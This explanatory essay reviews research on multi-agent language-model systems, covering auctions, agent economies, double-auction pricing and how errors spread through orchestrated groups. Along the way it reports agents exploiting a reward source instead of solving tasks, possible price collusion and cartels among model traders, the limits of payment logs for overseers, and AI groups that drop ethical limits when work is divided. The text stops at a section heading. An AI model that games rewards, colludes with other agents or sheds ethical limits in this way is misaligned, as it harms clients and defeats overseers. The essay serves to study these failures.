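*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a 2026 post on Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, compared a market with an orchestrator and a single strong model. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks for the comparison, five each in programming, reasoning and synthesis. The orchestrator split each task among three workers, had their combined answer criticized, and then revised it. In the market, three models bid on each task and a judge checked the winner's answer. If the answer failed, another model could try. The market also tracked each model's reputation.

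| Structure | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| Single model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Orchestrator | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market scored highest on reasoning, with 7.1 points against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the orchestrator. Much of this lead came from one probability problem, which only the market answered correctly. If all tasks counted equally, the single model must have outscored the market by about a point on the other ten. In programming, the market sent 9 of 15 runs to GPT-5.2, and 4 runs received no bids.

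The orchestrator did better than the single model on one programming task, reorganizing existing code. The task was easy to divide because one worker could handle validation, another the discount rules and a third the assembly of the result. The single model did better on tasks that required considering the whole design at once.

Krishnan notes that the sample is small. A half-point lead over 15 tasks is weak evidence that markets beat orchestrators in general. The experiment also changed several things at once, and he attributes the market's success on reasoning partly to second attempts by a different model, which an orchestrator could also use. The cost difference is more convincing, because splitting, criticism and revision added to the orchestrator's costs on every task, even when the task didn't need them.

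### How the most overconfident agent wins

An agent that overrates itself is more likely to win an auction and then make the decision alone, whereas in a vote it would still have only one vote. When tasks are auctioned, the group's error can therefore be larger than its typical member's, even if the agents are neither too confident nor too modest on average.

Suppose one agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and every other agent on 50%. Each estimates its own chance of success with a random error, typically about 15 points up or down, and the agent with the highest estimate gets the task. With two agents, the stronger one wins 83% of the time and the group succeeds on 67% of tasks. With nine agents, those figures fall to 47% and 59%, because each extra bidder makes it more likely that a weaker agent will overestimate itself enough to win, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

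Overconfidence can change which agent wins only when some agents are more overconfident than others. For example, the average forecasts of Gemini and GPT-5.2 differed by 30 points on tasks they solved equally often. A correction like Agora's can remove a steady difference of this kind, but not errors that vary unpredictably from task to task.

When no agent can do a task, shared overconfidence keeps the group from noticing that it should ask for help. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A company can send a task to a person when no agent's corrected bid reaches a set minimum.

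Penalties help only if agents change their bids after losses. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts one after another, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve about half of the tasks. They mostly made sensible decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. In an auction where agents have no lasting wealth to lose, a model like GPT-4.1 could keep winning tasks.

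## Markets in which agents pay each other

In the auctions described so far, one buyer pays for each piece of work. Agents can also pay one another. Each agent buys an unfinished task from the previous one, works on it and sells it to the next, and the last one collects a reward from outside the group. Nobody has to plan the sequence of steps, because an agent can join whenever it expects to earn more from the task than it pays for it.

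### Knowledge that a planner lacks

The argument for such markets goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo, and that people can't pass all of it on to a central planner. Prices let them act on such knowledge without sharing it. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know which happened.

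An orchestrator is in the planner's position when its workers know things that aren't in their reports. But the comparison is limited, because a company can copy everything one agent has read into another agent's prompt, if it fits in the context window, and can't do that with a person's experience.

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) turned the idea of agents paying each other into a learning algorithm called the Hayek Machine. In a later version, described in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), each agent is a short computer program with some money. It estimates the value of the position its next action would lead to and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward and the next winner's bid. Rich agents create mutated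 copies of themselves, and agents whose money falls below their starting capital are removed.

The main test was a puzzle in which the agents rearrange colored blocks on three stacks until one stack matches a fourth. Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all random puzzles with 200 blocks in the target stack, while competing methods could handle at most eight blocks.

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this to two rules: every part of the puzzle has an owner, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also make only profitable deals, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the group's total reward from outside. When the researchers allowed money to be created without anyone paying it, the agents learned to exploit its source instead of solving puzzles. In another test, the highest bidder was more likely to win but not certain to, and the agents never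 solved puzzles with more than six blocks. An earlier system by John Holland split each reward among all active agents, so an agent could profit by being active at the right time even if it did harm.

### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this economy with language models. All the agents in a group run the same model and differ only in their prompts, bids and money. One prompt, the trigger, describes when the agent should act, and another describes what it should do.

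At each step, every agent reads the current state of the task and checks its trigger. Of the agents whose triggers apply, the one with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system itself (the "house") if it is the first. If agent *a* acts after agent *a′*, bids *b* and receives reward *r*, their wealth *W* changes as follows:

W(a) ← W(a) − b + r

W(a′) ← W(a′) + b

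Agents also pay rent every few tasks, so one that never acts eventually runs out of money. The system deletes bankrupt agents and adds new ones. Some are mutated copies of the richest agent, and others are failed agents with corrected prompts. At the first step where a new agent's trigger applies, its bid is permanently set slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one try. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the models choose their own bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

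Fixed bids can still come to reflect the value of the work, because agents replace one another. Suppose an agent bids 4 to act at a point in a task where acting brings in 5 on average. It gains an average of 1 each time and becomes rich, so the system copies it, and the copy bids 4.1 and takes over. Further copies push the bid toward 5, while any agent that bids more than 5 loses money and disappears. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available agent's work if the same situation keeps recurring, average payoffs stay stable and good new agents keep arriving.

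### A ledger for one task

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in that order, with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and success brings a reward of 6.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Gain if the task succeeds | Gain if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Executor | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier | 4 | nothing | 2 | −4 |

If the task succeeds, the gains add up to 4, the reward minus the 2 the planner paid the house. If it fails, the verifier loses 4 and the planner still gains 1, even if a bad plan caused the failure.

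Repeated rounds can correct this, but agents that may have done nothing wrong can go bankrupt first. Suppose the planner's plans always fail and the verifier starts with 10. After two failures the verifier has 2 left, and the third bankrupts it. The system deletes the verifier, restores the other agents' balances to what they were before the third task, and runs the task again. The planner loses its gain from the third task but keeps its gains from the first two. With no verifier to pay it, the executor now loses 3 on every failure. A new verifier hardly helps, because without competitors it enters with a bid close to zero. Once the executor is bankrupt too, the planner has no buyer and loses 2 each time.

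The correction is much faster if an executor can recognize a bad plan. The executor's trigger then doesn't apply, so nobody buys the plan and the planner loses money immediately.

If no agent can tell good plans from bad ones, the planner may never lose money for an occasional mistake. The verifier pays 4 for a chance to earn 6, so it breaks even when two thirds of the tasks succeed. If the planner ruins a quarter of the tasks, the verifier still earns an average of 0.5 per task. All three agents stay solvent if the rent is low, and the planner receives 3 for every plan, good or bad. A mutated planner that bids 2.1 would replace it whether its plans were better or worse.

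The market also can't correct a faulty reward. If the company pays for any login code that passes its tests, and no test uses two devices, the agents profit from code with the logout flaw. Qi and colleagues switch off payments, bankruptcies and mutations after training, so the group no longer corrects itself when they test it.

### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues deliberately limited what each agent could do. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. On financial research tasks, each agent had one of four tools. The table lists the best results separately from the means.

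| Task | Best | Mean | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 43.9% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 65.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 20.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% best and 1.8% mean for GEA, a method in which unrestricted agents improve themselves |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 657 | 673 | 930 for OpenEvolve, an agent that evolves programs |

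On MATH, the group's best result is 5 points above the single agent's score, which is the model's officially reported one, but the group's mean is 8 points below that score. On the scientific questions, the mean covers versions of the group from different stages of training. If the MATH mean does too, it understates the fully trained group's performance, while the best result overstates it because that version was chosen by its test score.

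The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so the best scientific result is four correct answers against one. The data-transfer result is more convincing because even the average cost of three attempts, 673, was far below OpenEvolve's, though elsewhere the paper gives 673 as the cost of the best attempt. The best of 30 attempts by a group without market selection cost 999.

The fifth task was to fit 24 neural network computations onto a chip, scored by energy use multiplied by delay (lower is better). The economy averaged 39.3, compared with 80.2 for DOSA, a specialized program. A single unrestricted agent running the same model scored 43.1, so most of the improvement over DOSA came from using a language model.

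The groups described in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) had 10 to 17 agents. The researchers still plan to compare such groups with single models on equal computing budgets.

### Which parts of the economy matter

To find out what each part contributes, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy in the financial test:

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
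| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Removing either source of new prompts hurt performance much more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts in response to success and failure, which would not require bids. On MATH, keeping the auction but charging ten times the rent, paying a fifth of the reward, or paying four times the reward lowered the mean to between 39.0% and 41.8%, and the best result to between 44% and 47%.

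Qi and colleagues added an unrestricted agent to the financial group. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each.

In the scientific test, descendants of one executor handled nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Their prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. As these executors took over checks that had needed a separate verifier, the auctions began to select different sequences of agents. A group can lose its independent reviewer this way even if nobody decides to remove it.

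### Agents that learn what to bid

The learning agents that Gemp and colleagues tested in October 2026 can bargain, unlike agents with fixed bids. In these markets, an agent's value for a task is roughly the price it expects from the next agent minus its own computing cost, and it bids a fraction ξ of that value. If it expects to sell for $0.90 after spending $0.10, its value is $0.80. With ξ at 0.9, it bids $0.72 and expects a profit of $0.08 if it wins.

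Such a market fails if some step has only one possible buyer. In the ledger above, a lone verifier that could choose its bid would offer 1 cent instead of 4. The executor, which paid 3, would lose money and leave, and the planner would then have no buyer. Gemp and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated translation market with one agent for each pair of languages. With two slightly different competitors per pair, two of the four methods for learning bids kept the market going, and with four competitors all four methods did. The market could also fail if competitors were identical, because they would raise their bids until none of them made a profit, and their owners would have no reason to take part.

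The researchers then used agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the News Market, eight publisher agents searched four separate document collections, and a ninth agent wrote the answer. In HotPotQA, ten agents held one paragraph each and three others could answer. The table shows accuracy and the cost per task in US cents:

| Test | Market | One agent, same model | One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
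| News Market | 73.4%, 0.10¢ | 48.4%, 0.03¢ | 78.8%, 1.06¢ |
| HotPotQA | 85.0%, 0.34¢ | 84.8%, 0.04¢ | 91.2%, 1.68¢ |

In the News Market, the market did much better than one agent and cost a tenth as much as the larger model. In HotPotQA, it cost eight times as much as one agent of the same model and was no more accurate. Performance also depends heavily on how agents learn to bid. With a different learning method, the market scored only 40.0% in the News Market, below the single agent.

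A third test, on hard math problems, used the market to decide when to stop. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and one could only submit the current answer. The group stopped when the submitter bid the most, meaning no agent valued further work more than submitting. The market solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for an orchestrator that decided from a prompt and 69.2% for a single attempt.

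These markets still depended on a central model to score each agent's relevance before the agents bid. On HotPotQA, that model accounted for about 94% of the cost. The experiments therefore support a market guided by a central model more than they support Hayek's stronger claim that no central mind needs to survey the whole.

### Do model traders find the right price?

Hayek's argument also requires that prices settle at levels that reflect what the traders know. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that small groups of people can reach such prices in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make public offers. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 buying and 11 selling agents (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, 2026).

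Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium, where the number of units that buyers want equals the number that sellers offer, six units would change hands at $2.00. The agents didn't know this. They traded for five rounds, and each could buy or sell one unit per round. The table shows the fifth round, averaged over ten runs for each model:

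| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | $0.23 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | $0.56 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | $0.31 | 67% |
| People in 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | $0.07 | not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved steadily toward the equilibrium, and even they remained about three times as scattered as prices in human markets. The larger models showed no clear trend. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved the best offer by one cent at a time and waited for the gap to close, so many rounds ended before profitable trades took place. Each round stopped after 300 turns, so more time might have helped, but a group that has to finish a job can't wait indefinitely for its agents to agree on a price.

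### Underbidding and reputation

Agents that compete for many jobs in a row can also invest in their future. In *AI-Work*, a simulated job market by Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, each agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training a skill. The platform ranks bids by the score

q^0.6 · x^(−0.4),

where *q* is the agent's reputation from 0 to 1 and *x* is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 can therefore outrank one with 0.8 that asks for the full budget, but only by asking for less than about 65% of it. The platform also adds some random variation.

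Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2% and bid 74% of the budget.

The platform's rules changed how the agents behaved. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they trained less and undercut one another, and winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget on average. Paying agents by quality instead of a flat fee more than doubled the clients' average benefit, but its effect on training varied with the reputation system. In the main experiments, a formula calculated the quality of the work from each agent's skill, so the results concern bidding more than real work.

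In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) had 25 agents trade real tasks, such as editing documents and analyzing data. The buying agent must pay half the agreed price and decides whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work. Per completed task, the market produced 1.58 times as much value, after subtracting computing costs, as agents that did all their own tasks.

However, the buyers were poor judges of middling work. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5. Agents that paid more fully tended to end up richer, which suggests that buyers benefited from a good reputation.

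Two changes to the rules backfired. When agents could see which model ran each trading partner, trade between different models fell sharply, and quality and wealth did not improve as expected. Replacing the poorest agents six times as fast made both the work and the agents' finances worse. Economy of Minds also relies on replacing agents that lose money, so its results may depend on how quickly it replaces them.

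### Collusion

Sellers collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing. Struski and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Fish, Lin, Agrawal and their colleagues on collusion among language models that set prices. Agrawal's group treated high prices and repeated price cuts of only one cent as signs of collusion.

Those signs are ambiguous. In the double auctions, agents also moved in one-cent steps, and the average price among Gemini agents was 12% above equilibrium in the last round. Prices among GPT-5.4 agents were 9% below it, which colluding sellers would not want. Struski and colleagues conclude that a high price is weak evidence of collusion unless researchers know what the same models charge when they aren't colluding. A fair test would compare markets that differ only in whether the agents can coordinate.

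Repeated dealing between the same agents is also ambiguous. Agents in *Diagon* returned to the same partners far more often than expected by chance, and favored their own model family when they could identify it. Either habit could look like a cartel in a payment log, although Liu and colleagues interpret the repeated dealing as a search for trustworthy partners.

Bankruptcy is a limited defense against cartels. Payments between members cancel out, so a cartel's total wealth depends only on what it pays to and receives from everyone else. Suppose two executors buy a plan for 3, pass it back and forth several times and sell it to the verifier for 4. Together they gain 1, however many useless steps they added. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eliminates a cartel if every part of it that could survive loses money to outsiders on average. Otherwise the cartel may persist or become a monopoly.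 Gemp and colleagues leave collusion to future work, and Chiu and colleagues don't model agents that collude by communicating.

### What a price record tells an overseer

A payment log records which agents acted, in what order, what each paid and who collected the reward. An overseer can use it to find the agents that contributed to a piece of login code or to notice that one executor's work has begun to sell for less.

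The log doesn't record why the price fell. The work may have become worse, but a buyer may also have lost its competitors or misjudged the work, or buyers may have agreed to pay less. Hayek pointed out that people who use tin don't need to know why its price changed, but an engineer who has to repair the system does need to know the cause. Profits can also be misleading. In the ledger, the planner gained from a task that its own mistake ruined.

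To find that mistake, an investigator needs the plan and a record of the prompts the agents had at the time, since the system may later delete or rewrite those prompts. Balances alone may also not show a failed attempt, because Economy of Minds resets the surviving agents' money after a bankruptcy.

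## Controlled comparisons and how errors spread

When agents divide a task and the result needs every part, each added part is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has ten subtasks and the agents get each one wrong 5% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a checker reads all ten parts and catches 80% of the mistakes, 1% of the subtasks are still wrong, and the chance that the task fails drops to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

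This calculation assumes that mistakes on different subtasks are independent, that any one of them ruins the task, and that the checker repairs whatever it catches without spoiling correct work. Most importantly, it assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the workers'. Suppose the checker can't judge 20% of the subtasks and approves them anyway. If workers also find those subtasks hard, the checker will miss more than one mistake in five. With a correlation of 0.2 between the workers' mistakes and the subtasks the checker can't judge, an error remains in 2.7% of the subtasks and the task fails 24% of the time. At 0.39, the average correlation Kohli found between the errors of nine models, the task fails 36% of the time and the checker barely helps. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) proves limits on how many errors a required second approval can stop, also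 taking correlation into account.

Adding more checkers that run the same model may not help much. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read each other's answers to grade-school math problems and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one other agent and by 26.6 points with 29 others. Part of the gain probably came from reasoning for longer, since a single agent with five times the token budget improved by 12.4 points.

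### Five structures on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, later revised), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared several structures while trying to keep the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

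A single agent was the baseline for four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Centralized groups had an orchestrator that directed workers over several rounds. Decentralized groups debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator, but their workers could also message each other. The main experiments used at most four agents. Every structure had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each member of a group got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

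The table shows average success rates for three of the structures. It also gives the task-level error ratio, which is error amplification measured in failed tasks. A value below 1 means the group did better.

| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator | Error ratio | Independent agents | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 | 55% | 0.69 |
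| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 | 21% | 1.16 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 | 56% | 1.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 1.03 | 44.4% | 1.16 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 1.10 | 35.0% | 0.99 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 | 17.0% | 1.92 |

Kim and colleagues report changes relative to the single agent's score. These range from +80.8% (a gain of 28 percentage points) for an orchestrator on financial analysis to −70.0% (a loss of 40 points) for independent agents on planning. The average change over all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%.

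The financial tasks were easy to divide. One worker could follow news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less. Planning tasks, such as building a stone wall in Minecraft, were hard to divide. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker and an inventory check to another, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up steps that the group needed for the task.

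Debate did better than an orchestrator on web research and office tasks, where it scored 9.2% and 5.6% higher than a single agent. Both did worse than a single agent on planning, but debate lowered the score by less. On financial analysis, debate came close to the orchestrator, with a success rate of 60.9%.

### What coordination costs

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 11.4 turns (58% more), debating groups 26.1 (263% more), groups with an orchestrator 27.7 (285% more) and hybrid groups 44.3 (515% more). Kim and colleagues report these percentages as overhead, which they describe as the number of messages between agents in one place and as extra turns in another, but the percentages match the turns.

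Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, whatever the structure. That left a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid group about 110, so the members of a large group have few tokens for reasoning between messages.

However, the groups probably used more computing. According to Kim and colleagues, a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a group with an orchestrator. The two had almost the same average success rate on the first four benchmarks (46.6% and 46.3%), so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. The matched budget apparently left out some of the tokens used for communication. The extra computing makes the groups' losses on planning more striking, but it may also explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

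In a side test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues predict that ten agents would need about 157 turns per task, but this is only a rough estimate because they extrapolated it from a curve fitted to the averages of a few small groups.

### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues found that groups help less when a single agent already does well, and put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This rule held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on the software and command-line benchmarks.

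The exact threshold deserves little weight because it comes from dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first is so uncertain that it could be zero or negative. Some of the averages also don't fit the threshold. Debate helped on office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and an orchestrator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34.4%.

Kim and colleagues call this decline their most robust finding because the term for the single-agent score remains statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. But that term only shows that configurations score higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The decline is measured by a different term, which combines the single-agent score with the number of agents, and they describe it as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. Some decline is still likely, since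 a better single agent leaves fewer mistakes for a group to correct.

### Two measures of error amplification

The study estimates, from the tokens in execution traces, how much extra work results from failures of coordination. On this measure, a single agent has a value of 1.0, groups with an orchestrator 4.4, hybrid groups 5.1, debating groups 7.8 and independent agents 17.2. People often quote the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as how many times independent agents and groups with an orchestrator amplify errors, but they aren't ratios of failed tasks.

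The task-level ratios are far smaller. Kim and colleagues put them at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the ratios in the table average 1.06 for an orchestrator and 1.19 for independent agents. The single agents failed more than half of these tasks, so no group could fail even twice as often, let alone 17.2 times as often.

The effect also varies by task, and an average hides how much. An orchestrator reduced failures by 43% on financial analysis, where the ratio is (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.57, but increased them by 66% on planning, where it is (1 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.568) = 1.66.

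The trace measure can't capture this difference because Kim and colleagues give each structure a single value and apply it to every benchmark. It is also hard to interpret, because the highest value belongs to the independent agents, which never communicate and had no coordination failures in a separate count of error types. When the researchers accounted for other features of each configuration, the measure alone had no significant relationship with success (p = 0.66), although its combination with the single-agent score did (p = 0.02).

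Error rates by type are better evidence that orchestrators catch mistakes. Agents lost track of something established earlier in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Contradictions fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator alone to 12.4% in hybrid groups, where workers also message each other directly.

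These results don't show that an orchestrator is better than a vote, because the program that joined the independent agents' outputs didn't compare them or count votes. One agent's mistake went straight into the result even if the others had the right answer. The study also didn't include an auction or any other market.

### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the coordination overhead. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, is 0.373 on configurations left out of the fitting. A formula that uses only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360 with four parameters instead of 20, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. Of the four versions they tried, the full formula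 also does worst on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters.

The formula is better at choosing a structure. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a method based only on the model's ability and 20% for guessing. This is the more useful result, because a company mainly needs to know which structure will do best. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. A single agent beat every kind of group on planning, for example, so one can infer a lot about the right choice from other models' results on the same benchmark.

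The formula predicted scores much less accurately on a benchmark that was not used to fit it. The data are also noisy, because the software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points either way for each configuration. A company with a new kind of task would probably learn more from a small trial of two or three structures than from the formula.

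### One faulty agent

The Google and MIT study measured mistakes that agents happened to make. Inserting a fault on purpose shows more directly how an error spreads. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), using six existing systems of two to five agents running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered the messages it sent.

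Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can compare them. One of their two hierarchies was a debate with a judge. The orchestrator in the login review can't compare answers this way, because each of its workers has a different part of the code. There were only two systems per structure, so other differences between the systems may also have affected the ranking.

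Faults in agents that assign work did more harm than faults in agents that carry it out. In one system, programming accuracy was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. But the orchestrator doesn't always need the strongest model. In the web research test by Kim and colleagues, groups with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than groups with a strong orchestrator and weak workers in all three model families.

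### A second route for the evidence

Hierarchies did far worse in a newer experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents that were otherwise working normally. Some messages never arrived, and others were late, incomplete, out of date or altered. The tests covered 100 tasks, three models and 15,882 faults. The table shows how often each structure still succeeded.

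| Structure | How information reaches the final decision | Success despite a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From a planner to a worker, a verifier and a decider | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From one worker to a supervisor | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in the sequential structure, plus a direct route from worker to decider | 53.0% |

The hierarchy had only one worker and one route for evidence, so its supervisor had nothing to compare that evidence with. This probably explains why the ranking differs from the one Huang and colleagues found. A second source of information seems to matter more than an agent in charge.

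The flat structure's advantage came partly from the experiment's design, because its extra, direct route carried the worker's evidence as it was before the fault. When the worker's message to the next agent was lost, this route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came before the two routes split, the extra route changed the rate by less than a point. Zhou and colleagues also required supporting evidence on some tasks, so a correct answer could count as a failure if part of the evidence was missing.

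Changing the structure helped more than changing the model. On a set of directly comparable faults, switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

Sending another copy of corrupted evidence by a second route did not correct the error, but getting a fresh reading from the source could. In a test where the fault reached every route, including the one used for recovery, all 18 runs failed.

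Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. In the login review, a missing report would be obvious, but a neatly formatted report could arrive without the paragraph about customers who use two devices. The second route mostly prevented the obvious failures, so just over half of those that remained gave no immediate sign.

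### Errors at the center and errors that spread

The damage from a fault also depends on its position. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents in different networks and made six of them faulty, usually by using a weaker model. On a safety test, 94% of the agents ended with the right answer when the one sound agent was at the center of a star, but only 34% did when a faulty agent was at the center. The figure was 74% when every agent was connected to every other, and 46% in a chain. The structure mattered much less on math problems, where results ranged from 69% to 87%. These percentages are rough because each test had only ten questions, and the researchers chose questions that strong models answered well and weak models answered badly.

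Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through a group and described its spread much as epidemiologists describe an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. Early on, the claim spreads if

β · ρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one. For such groups, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If one of five agents holds the claim, each of the other four has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round, so about 2.5 agents hold it on average after one round.

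The claim eventually reached 100% of the agents in groups with a central hub, 98% in fully connected groups, 92% in chains, and 82% in chains with extra links between agents at the same stage. Once the hub had adopted the claim, it passed the claim on to every worker. The final shares differed less between structures than one might expect, because agents almost never dropped a claim they had adopted (the estimated chance was at most 2.5% per round).

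A group can limit the damage from a faulty agent by replacing it, as PANDA does. In one version of Laws and Nita-Rotaru's test, every worker could search all the pages. One faulty agent then lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 1.0% in AgentNet's chain, but only from 64.5% to 58.5% in PANDA's.

Different structures also tend to produce different kinds of mistakes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compares labeled failures from several frameworks and finds that layered pipelines tend to lose information between stages. In groups with a central agent, the center's standard for checking work drifts away from what the workers are doing. When agents share a common pool of messages, later readers reinterpret what earlier ones meant. The association between structure and type of mistake is strong, but the frameworks also differ in other ways, so structure may not cause all of it.

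### How well a checker works

Huang and colleagues also tested an inspector that read and corrected every message, much like the checker in the opening calculation. In one chain of three agents, a faulty programmer lowered accuracy on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding the inspector raised it to 74.4%. Telling the agents to challenge one another's work alone raised it to 70.7%, and using both measures raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

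Those results probably overstate how well an inspector catches ordinary mistakes. The researchers made the programmer faulty on purpose, so the same model, acting as an inspector, could recognize many of its errors. When a model makes a mistake because it misunderstands the problem, an inspector running that model is likely to misunderstand it too. In all six systems, agents could also overlook a bug if a comment in the code claimed that someone had already fixed it.

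## When divided work drops ethical limits

An inspector can only correct violations of standards it knows. Some standards, such as a rule against harming users, apply to the whole product, and an orchestrator that splits the work may leave such a rule out of every worker's instructions. Every worker can then follow its instructions while the finished product breaks the rule.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether agents drop ethical limits when they divide work. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organization", their term for a group of agents with different roles that communicate and share a goal. Both used the same model, which was Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiments.

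### Twelve tasks with a built-in conflict

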